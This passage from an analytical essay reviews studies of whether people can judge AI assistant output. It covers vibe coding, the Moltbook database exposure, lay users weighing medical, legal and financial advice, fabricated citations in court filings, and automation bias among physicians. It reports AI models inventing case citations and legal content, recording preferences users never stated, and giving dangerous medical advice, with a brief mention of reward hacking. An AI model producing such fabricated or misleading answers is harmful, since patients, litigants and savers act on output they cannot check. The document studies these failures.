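The students also took a computer science test, wrote an essay explaining a technical idea, and took a short test of general reasoning. The quality of their applications correlated with their computer science scores at 0.39 and with their essay scores at 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Together, the two scores explained about 21% of the variation in application quality between students. Students one standard deviation above average on the computer science test scored roughly 0.07 higher on application quality, which ran from 0 to 1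 and averaged 0.45.

After Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled for general reasoning, the correlation with computer science fell to 0.28 but remained statistically significant, while the correlation with writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant. Students who used language models more often tended to do somewhat worse (−0.26). Thorgeirsson and colleagues speculate that weaker writers may use the models more or that heavy use may harm writing.

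The students couldn't see the code, so if knowing computer science helped them, it must have helped in some way other than reading it. Those who knew more may have been better at breaking a program into parts and describing each one, or at guessing the cause of a wrong result. Thorgeirsson and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound on the value of such knowledge, because with ordinary tools the students could also edit the code. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show whether teaching people computer science would make them better at vibe coding.

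This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding about occupations, but both could be true because the participants worked on different kinds of problems. Anthropic's users worked on their own problems, which many of them understood well. In Zurich, the sample application showed everybody the same correct result, and a counter told students which features they hadn't yet tried. That removed most of the advantage of knowing the field and left differences in how well people could specify and test a program. If both findings are true, an accountant who also knows some computer science would do best.

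The Zurich study provides little evidence about complete beginners, because all its participants had passed an introductory computing course and had used language models for programming. People without any training might have done considerably worse. The scores also covered only the applications' visible behavior, so a student whose meal planner worked well but stored its data carelessly would have lost no points.

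### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, attracted enormous attention at the end of January 2026. Its founder said on X that he "didn’t write a single line of code" for it and that AI had turned his idea for its architecture into a working site. Visitors could see agents posting and votes adding up.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the problem within minutes, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. Sites that use Supabase normally include a key in the code they send to every visitor's browser. This key is safe to publish if the owner has also set rules, known as row level security, for who may read or change each row of the database. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave anyone access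 to the whole database.

To test this, the researchers used the key to request the names and credentials of three agents. A protected database would have returned an empty list or an error, but Moltbook's returned the credentials. Anyone could have read roughly 1.5 million of them, enough to take over every account on the site, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. The researchers also edited a live post.

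The repair took a little over three hours from first contact and went through several rounds. The Moltbook team first protected three tables, then the private messages and some others. The researchers then found they could still change posts. After the team blocked that, the researchers found more open tables, one with more than 29,000 email addresses. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, discovered the missing rules independently.

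It is unclear how much better a programmer would have done. Wiz does not say that the founder cannot program, and his remark about architecture suggests some technical knowledge, so the case is about a builder who did not write his code or, apparently, review it closely. Reading the site's code might not have revealed the fault, because a public key is normal there and the problem was a rule missing from the database. Someone who had worked with Supabase would have known to check for that rule. But professionals make such mistakes too, and Wiz compares the case with an earlier leak at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

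Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that his company had found the same simple exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. He did not say how many. Wiz also sells protection against such problems and writes about the sites that fail. Nobody can calculate how common the exposure is without knowing how many vibe-coded sites its researchers examined and found sound.

The episode gave misleading feedback on the assistant until the researchers stepped in. The founder had a working product and praised the AI in public. A session that ended that way would probably have met Anthropic's definition of a verified success, because it would have produced finished work and a satisfied user. The people with the most to lose were the site's roughly 17,000 registered agent owners, who had never dealt with the coding assistant and could not have rated its work.

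Wiz recommends fixes that don't depend on the builder noticing a problem. An assistant that sets up a Supabase database could turn on the access rules by default, and hosting platforms could scan sites for exposed credentials before publishing them. After a user accidentally removed files with Cowork, Anthropic made a comparable change by adding protection against deletion, according to Nolan. That user could see that the files were gone, whereas the missing access rules on Moltbook had no visible effect.

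## Can lay users tell good medical, legal and financial answers from bad ones?

A person who builds a booking site without reading its code can still click through it and notice a wrong total. Someone who asks an assistant about a headache, an eviction or a pension gets only text and must decide whether to act on it. Researchers have studied that decision in medicine, law and finance. Nearly all the studies used models from 2024 or 2025, and one used GPT-3, so the models' error rates are a poor guide to current assistants. The findings about users will probably hold for longer, because users don't learn medicine or law when a new model comes out.

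A lay user may end up with bad advice because she fails to recognise a wrong answer or to pick the right one from several. She may also leave out a fact the assistant needed, so that a capable model answers an incomplete question. A coding agent can open the project's files and find much of what the programmer forgot to mention, but a chatbot can't examine a patient.

### Ten scenarios, three chatbots and a search engine

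The largest of the medical experiments is a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday symptoms and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

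In late 2024, 1,298 UK adults each worked through one or two medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. Researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. They all then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice.

Participants who used chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing the right course of action. About 43% of all participants chose it, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Chatbot users were worse at naming a relevant condition, with the odds of success 1.76 times higher in the control group. If a third of chatbot users named one, which is about the most the published figures allow, that ratio implies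 that about 47% of the control group did.

The models had done well on the same scenarios when tested without human users. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model named one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
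| The participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Much of the drop between the first two rows came from facts that participants left out. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

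The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

The drop between the second and third rows comes from participants failing to recognize relevant conditions. With GPT-4o, at most just over half of the participants who had a relevant condition on the screen passed it on. Across all three models, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants named at the end. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. One explained a choice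 by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25 for taking part. A real patient might try harder, or might be too frightened to think clearly. A patient can also choose the right action without naming the right condition. Bean and colleagues reran the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, told to act like someone with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and their results on a given scenario did not predict how people did on it. A developer who relied on simulated patients could easily miss the problem before release.

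### Judging a finished medical answer

An experiment can test recognition alone by giving participants both a question and a finished answer, so that they have no facts to supply. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where registered doctors reply to patients. GPT-3 answered each question, and four doctors graded the answers. The researchers classed 56% of them as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Three groups of about 100 lay people then each took part in one experiment, reading ten questions, each paired with a doctor's answer, a high-accuracy GPT-3 answer or a low-accuracy one. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

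The first group had to say whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about what they would get by guessing, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The second group judged quality without being told the source. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their trustworthiness ratings followed the same order, but they were about equally inclined to follow all three kinds of advice.

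The lay readers rejected the worse AI answers more often than the better ones, 13% of the time compared with 5%, but this difference is nearly useless as a filter. If 44% of the AI's answers were of low accuracy and readers rejected answers at these rates, 42% of the answers they approved would still be of low accuracy. The programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues were also poor judges, but their approval rates for correct and incorrect assertions differed by 23 points, compared with 8 here. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to show how much expertise helps.

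Some of the "low accuracy" answers may also have been better than that label suggests. The doctors graded each answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low. Many of the answers the lay readers accepted may therefore have been doubtful or incomplete rather than plainly wrong. The graders knew they were grading an AI, which may have lowered their grades. When six other doctors assessed the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas doctors who knew the source marked the AI down.

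The comparison with human doctors is weaker still. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that the doctors were volunteers on a forum, who were probably trying to be useful rather than to give their best possible answer. One of their replies restates the patient's question and ends by wishing her well. The most important finding here is the small gap between the good and bad AI answers, which doesn't depend on the doctors' effort.

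How often a lay user gets a bad answer depends on the model and the question. Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, held a competition at an American university in autumn 2024 in which students and staff put 212 real or imagined health questions to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. Nine doctors split the answers among themselves and rated 76.2% as valid (at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5) and 67.3% as posing little risk of harm. For GPT-4o the figures were 84.6% and 80.8%, but it gave only 26 of the answers.

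Together, these figures imply that at least 9% of all the answers were valid by the doctors' rating but still carried a substantial risk of harm. An answer can describe an illness accurately and still be dangerous for the person asking. A lay user who checks each statement in such an answer and finds it correct will be wrongly reassured.

The error rates are uncertain. Only one doctor rated each answer. The organisers gave cash prizes for the best answers, and $1,000 to the entrant whose submissions the doctors rated most harmful, so some of the 34 entrants probably looked for unusually good or harmful answers. Two thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has long been out of date.

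### Legal advice that people would act on

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with three UK lawyers on 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property, based on real questions from a Reddit forum. Lay people rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

Fifty participants who didn't know who had written the advice rated GPT-4o's answers 7.23 on average and the lawyers' answers 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants repeated the result, with a smaller gap (7.08 against 6.82). Another 50 participants, who could see the source of every answer, rated the two about equally. In a third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or a model had written each answer, and they did better than chance.

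Being able to recognise an AI's style did not make people wary of its advice. But the ratings measured willingness to act on the advice, not its soundness, so preferring GPT-4o may sometimes have been sensible. Its answers may also have been easier to follow.

GPT-4o and a lawyer both answered a question from someone whose father had a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name, explained the section as an offence of obstructing the road, and suggested a defence. The lawyer questioned whether the father had been driving, since the message said he "rode" over a speed bump. He then presumed that the ticket came under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which deals with a different kind of breach, and explained the possible fine. The lawyer had corrected a faulty question that GPT-4o accepted, but a reader who doesn't know the Acts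 may take his "if" and "I presume" as signs of a weaker answer.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case. The models scored satisfactorily on the questions, but the official examiners failed all of their judgments. The weaknesses included invented content, citations of the wrong provisions and poor argument. A reader without legal training would probably miss most of these, because a citation of the wrong provision looks like a correct one.

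Language models also graded the judgments, and their grades often differed from the examiners'. This matters because asking a second assistant is one of the few checks available to lay users. A second assistant may catch an invented case or a contradiction, but in this examination the automatic graders could not replace people who knew the law.

### What people do with legal advice from an AI

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 first-person accounts of using an AI for a real legal problem, posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. ChatGPT appeared in 90% of the accounts, and 77% of the people had the AI draft a document, such as a letter to a landlord or a court filing.

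Only 17.3% reported checking the advice independently, by asking a second model, looking up an authoritative source or consulting a professional. 19.6% posted the AI's advice for other Reddit users to assess while there was still time to change course. At least 63% mentioned neither. Owens and colleagues conclude that people mostly act on such advice because it reads like a lawyer's work and reassures them.

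As Owens and colleagues acknowledge, a post that doesn't mention checking the advice is weak evidence that the user didn't check it. Someone writing about a landlord may not mention that she looked up the statute. The figure for unchecked advice is therefore an upper limit. But the sample also leaves out everyone who acted on bad advice and never found out, or who was too embarrassed to post.

Among people who described a definite result, the study puts favourable accounts ahead of unfavourable ones by roughly 20 to 1, although its breakdown by type of opponent implies something closer to 11 to 1. Neither ratio measures accuracy, because a legal letter can succeed even if it gets the law wrong. In one account, a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited the relevant law. If the citation had been wrong, the landlord might have given in just as fast, and the tenant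 would have been just as satisfied.

People reported success less often when the other side had a lawyer (8 of 31) than when neither side had one (9 of 18). Owens and colleagues see this as the usual advantage of the side with more resources. Another possible reason is that an opposing lawyer can spot the claims in a letter that won't hold, as a programmer can spot errors in code. With so few cases, chance could also account for much of the difference.

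### Satisfaction with a financial adviser

The clearest test of whether users' ratings track the quality of advice comes from finance. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) recruited 64 people at a university who were interested in investing. Each played an investor described in a short story, such as one who wants steady dividends from established companies. A chatbot running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, interviewed participants about their needs. They then discussed four shares with it, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each.

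A financial expert had ranked the same shares by how well they suited each investor. The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Quality in this study therefore means suitability, not whether the shares later went up.

One group tried an adviser that ignored the interview and another that used it. The other group tried two advisers that both used the interview, an extroverted one that was warm and open and a conscientious one that was more reserved and careful. Participants rated each adviser from 1 to 7 after trying it.

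| Adviser | Agreement with the expert's ranking | Overall satisfaction | Willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the interview | 0.11 | 5.35 | 5.31 |
| Uses the interview | 0.31 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
| Uses the interview, conscientious | 0.26 | 5.27 | 4.89 |
| Uses the interview, extroverted | 0.12 | 5.58 | 5.46 |

Using the interview nearly tripled the agreement with the expert, but participants' ratings barely changed. They scored the two advisers almost equally on understanding their needs (5.76 for the one that ignored those needs and 5.72 for the other). Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that lay users cannot tell good advisers from bad ones.

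That slightly overstates the results. Satisfaction and willingness to use both tended to be higher for the better adviser, and participants rated it significantly higher for the financial knowledge it provided. With 29 usable participants, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two advisers apart.

Participants were 0.58 points more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one, a statistically significant difference, while using the client's actual needs raised willingness by only 0.17 points. Yet the people advised by the extrovert ranked the shares less like the expert did. The paper's abstract also reports greater satisfaction with the extrovert, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference in rankings may be chance too, since it rests on about thirty people ranking four shares each.

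Missing facts did as much damage in financial advice as in medicine. A human expert conducting the same interviews recorded 85% of the investors' preferences correctly, compared with 70% for the chatbots. For the investor who liked risk, the chatbots got 53% right, when guessing would give 50%. Some participants confused growth shares, which people buy because they expect a company to expand, with value shares, which look cheap for what the company is worth. One asked for shares in an industry that rises and falls with the economy, and also for shares that don't. The human expert worked with the same investor profiles and still recorded 89% of the risk-taker's preferences. The chatbots sometimes recorded preferences that the participant had not expressed.

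When the interview went badly, the adviser that used it steered people towards the wrong shares. Their rankings had a correlation of −0.23 with the expert's, worse than those of people whose adviser had no information about them. The published averages imply that this group had about eight people and gave the misinformed adviser an average satisfaction score of 5.4, compared with 5.1 for the uninformed one. Their willingness to use it was similar (4.9 against 5.0). The group is too small to prove much, but its scores would not have alerted a developer that the advice was worse than the uninformed adviser's.

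### Why the outcome seldom settles the question

In all these experiments, participants judged the advice before seeing its results. Outside an experiment, programmers can often tell from the results whether advice was good, and can even run two versions of a function on the same input and compare them. Patients, tenants and savers can seldom judge advice this way, because the results arrive late and have other causes, and users can't see what would have happened with a better answer.

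One of the HealthTap questions came from a parent whose three-month-old had a cough but no fever and was feeding well. A good answer gives the danger signs, such as struggling to breathe or feeding poorly. Suppose an assistant leaves them out and says only that coughs usually pass. The baby gets better within a week, as most babies would, and the parent remembers a helpful answer. The omission would matter only to the few parents whose baby got worse, and they might blame the illness rather than the answer.

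In the study by Schneiders and colleagues, one planning question came from a householder whose council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying to avoid fines. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits doesn't need permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the house is listed or stands in a conservation area or national park. A householder outside those exceptions who followed GPT-4o's advice would put up a timber fence, hear no more from the council, and conclude that the advice had worked, without ever learning that she could have had the metal one.

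In finance, luck can make bad advice look good. Suppose a saver needs her money in three years and should put it in a safe deposit, but the assistant misunderstands her and recommends shares. If shares rise in three out of four such periods, three out of four savers who get this advice will come out ahead and be glad of it. In those periods, savers who got the right advice will see that their neighbours did better. Feedback gathered after three years would favour the bad advice.

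Experts can't settle which advice is better by reading it either. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of advising others, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. The raters preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the most popular human ones, and the gap grew when they ranked the replies by likely long-term benefit. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure. But nobody had followed any of this advice, so the rankings for long-term benefit were predictions.

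Studying a large group can provide a comparison that a single user lacks. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbot users could not tell from their own conversations that they would have done at least as well with a search engine. This became clear only when they were compared with a control group of people who had the same symptoms.

### The errors that lay users do catch

Some lay users in the same studies caught mistakes without waiting for an outcome. In the medical trial, some participants noticed that the chatbot had gone wrong and redirected it. One held back some symptoms and later used them to test the conditions the model suggested, much as programmers use hidden tests to catch special-casing. This method needs no medical training, but a user who withholds the wrong symptom may get a worse answer.

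About 13% of the Reddit accounts describe invented or incorrect law or citations that somebody noticed. One person nearly failed to deliver court papers to the other party because ChatGPT had made up a court's address. Another, facing eviction, found that it had counted a caregiver's grants as income. Fifteen people put the same question to several models and looked for disagreements, and one described this as making the models "argue with each other".

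Most of these errors concern something that a lay user can look up or already knows. A user can check whether an address exists, and a person who lives on grants may well know how the rules treat them. Entrants in the competition run by Mingole and colleagues had to find a credible source that confirmed or contradicted each answer, and any patient with an internet connection can do the same. Looking things up works less well for errors of omission, such as the missing danger signs or the rule about fences, because there is no statement to check. Comparing answers from several models might reveal an omission, but they may all leave out the same point.

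Lay users can also ask experts to check an answer, as about 30 people tried to do by posting their AI's advice on Reddit. Posts in the three legal forums drew only 2.5 replies on average, but two thirds of those replies discussed the substance of the legal problem. Posts in forums about AI tools averaged 38.4 replies, of which about one in nine dealt with the substance. Many of the others were off topic or questioned whether the story was genuine.

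## Do doctors and lawyers check their assistants as programmers do?

Doctors and lawyers have the training that lay users lack to check an assistant's advice, and many now use assistants in their own work. If expertise were enough, they would catch bad answers about as readily as programmers catch bad code, so their mistakes help separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the field. The evidence on lawyers comes mostly from court decisions, and the evidence on doctors mostly from experiments that gave them wrong advice.

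### Invented citations in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent those decisions, complete with party names and case numbers. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan ordered two lawyers to pay $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a public database of such incidents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 incidents by late November 2026.

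An entry normally means that a court found or implied that a party had relied on false AI-generated material, usually fake citations. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Many entries record only a warning.

Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted the entries in October 2026. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives almost the same split for June, when there were 1,058 US cases. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 as of mid-October.

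The two categories are imprecise. The database lists Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, as representing himself, but he had an attorney. Cohen, who had been disbarred by then, found three cases with Google's chatbot Bard and sent them to the attorney, who put them in a court filing. Each apparently thought the other was responsible for checking them. Another of Cohen's lawyers discovered that the cases did not exist.

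These counts can't be turned into rates, because nobody knows how many filings people write with an assistant, how many of those contain invented cases, or how many of the inventions go unnoticed. The split between lawyers and self-represented people therefore doesn't show who checks more carefully. If lawyers submitted ten AI-assisted filings for every one from a self-represented person, a lawyer's filing would be about one-fifteenth as likely as a self-represented person's to end up in the database. If the two groups submitted equal numbers, it would be about two-thirds as likely.

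The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. That may well be right, given how many briefs courts receive. But the count may also have fallen because judges stopped writing about errors that no longer surprise them, and some recent decisions may not have reached him yet.

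### A check that takes minutes

Even without a rate, the lawyers' entries count against the idea that expertise is enough. A lawyer knows what a citation is for and can look one up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that takes the user to the cited case if it exists. Developers can use another version to check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million known ones. Lawyers also bear some of the consequences of false citations. An Australian solicitor who submitted invented authorities from a module in his legal software lost the right to run his own practice and must work under supervision for two years.

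Some lawyers don't check an assistant's work even after being warned of a specific fault. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a first draft that Claude had written. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either absent from the original decisions or misrepresented them, and the lawyer had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course. Most users of an assistant don't get such a specific warning from an expert.

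A programmer would usually have discovered the equivalent mistake without deciding to check. If an agent writes code that calls a nonexistent function, the program stops with an error the first time that line runs. A word processor doesn't flag an invented case, so the lawyer finds out only if he or somebody else looks it up. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that no lawyer knows all past cases, so the format of a citation doesn't show whether the case exists.

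Looking up a citation catches only the crudest mistakes. The first two columns of the table below follow Hicks, and the third gives the most similar fault in a program.

| Mistake in a brief | What catches it | Similar fault in code |
|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | A free lookup | A call to a missing function, which causes an error |
| A real case that does not support the point | Reading the case | A function that runs but does something other than its name suggests |
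| A real case that a later court set aside | A citator, a service that tracks whether cases still stand | An outdated component with a known flaw |
| A needless concession to the other side | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | A design that ignores what the customer needs |

Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes made the last two kinds of mistake, the silent defects of legal work. LawDistrict analysed 3,609 documented errors from court filings and found that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Fabricated citations probably make up a smaller share of all mistakes in AI-assisted briefs, because they are the easiest to prove.

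### Opponents and judges

Every lawyer in the database is there because someone else checked their work. In court, the other side is trained to find false citations and has a reason to look for them. In a 2024 Wisconsin case, a credit union told the court that the cases cited by a self-represented woman did not exist. Her reply brief cited eight new cases, and the court could not find four of those either. In a New York case the same year, the defendants flagged several citations, and the court independently confirmed that they were fictitious.

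An opposing lawyer checking a brief is closer to a maintainer reviewing a proposed change than to a programmer reading her own agent's code, except that the lawyer wants the work to fail. Opponents are therefore good at finding some faults but no help with others. One who notices that the other side has conceded a point it could have won has good reason to keep quiet. Opponents also see only work that ends up in a dispute. It may be twenty years before anybody has a motive to attack a contract or will that an assistant drafted badly.

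Judges check too, as the one in Louisiana did, but they have little time for it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that the extra work falls on courts that already lack judges, and that judges have been tripped up themselves. The database partly measures how well the courts catch errors, so it would grow if judges and opponents became more vigilant, even if lawyers made no more mistakes than before.

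### Physicians given wrong advice

Medicine has no opposing side that reads every diagnosis, but unlike law it has randomised trials. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

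Doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases may have been nearer 28 points if the other half were unaffected. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

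Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy far more in an older experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced.

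Doctors may be deferring to advice in general, not to machines in particular. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

Experts should benefit most from seeing the evidence behind an answer, and on average they do benefit. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then answer again after seeing an assistant's answer with its sources and judging whether the sources supported it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

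In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so physicians who were already wavering may have been quicker to see support. Still, the physicians opened the sources and considered whether they backed the assistant's answer, as careful users should, and in 15 cases they saw support and gave up a correct answer. Looking up a legal citation settles whether the case exists, but a genuine, relevant passage from a dermatology textbook can still seem to support the wrong diagnosis.

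### What clinical experience adds

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes. In the study, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin conditions with an AI's diagnosis. When a language model wrote a plausible explanation for a wrong diagnosis, the lay people's accuracy fell by 21 points, while the physicians' accuracy held steady.

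The contrast between lay people and physicians is weaker than it seems because they did different tasks. Lay people chose between a melanoma and a harmless mole, and were right about 70% of the time without help. Physicians had to name the disease from scratch. Without help, their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The researchers therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version published in August 2026. Because the students and physicians did the same task, this difference suggests that clinical practice does protect against bad advice.

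The protection weakened, and physicians deferred more to the AI, when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This may matter for programmers too, because a coding agent normally writes the whole solution before they have thought through their own. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with code.

Studies in which the AI made its own mistakes found much less harm, but they counted all assessments, including the many in which the advice was right. The radiologists' figures count only cases with wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which included a trial of an AI for lung tissue,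 accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. An assistant that is seldom wrong can do little harm overall even if doctors nearly always follow its mistakes.

*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study from ordinary practice of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. So they overruled the machine about three times in four, which is better than the radiologists did. A heart tracing is a single page that many doctors can read themselves.

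Doctors also do better when something points out the doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial doesn't separate the effects of the two cues, but the traffic light worked roughly as an automatic test does for a programmer. Both draw attention to one piece of work and leave the judgement to the person.

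### Assistants only for clinicians

Some companies offer assistants only to professionals. ChatGPT for Clinicians is free for US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists whose status OpenAI has verified, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. TechTarget says its likely competitors include OpenEvidence, which aims to give physicians peer-reviewed information while they treat patients. Restricting access means someone with medical training reads each answer first, which removes some wrong answers but far from all, as the trials show.

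It could also give the developer better feedback, since a verified clinician's complaint is more likely to be correct than a patient's. But OpenAI describes feedback from a panel. It says that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and that their feedback has directly informed training. TechTarget's report gives a later figure of more than 700,000. These reviewers work for or with the developer, much like the people Anthropic trained to recognise reward hacking. The figures don't include hospital doctors who notice a wrong dose during a shift, correct it and move on.

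OpenAI may get little feedback from that doctor. Hospitals use a separate product, and their contracts cover patient information and usually limit what the supplier may do with the data. The developer could therefore find it especially hard to read the corrections typed into that product, even though they could be the most useful feedback in medicine.

The restriction has not solved the problem in law. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or a GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. These counts don't show which tools are more accurate, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each one.

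### How programming differs

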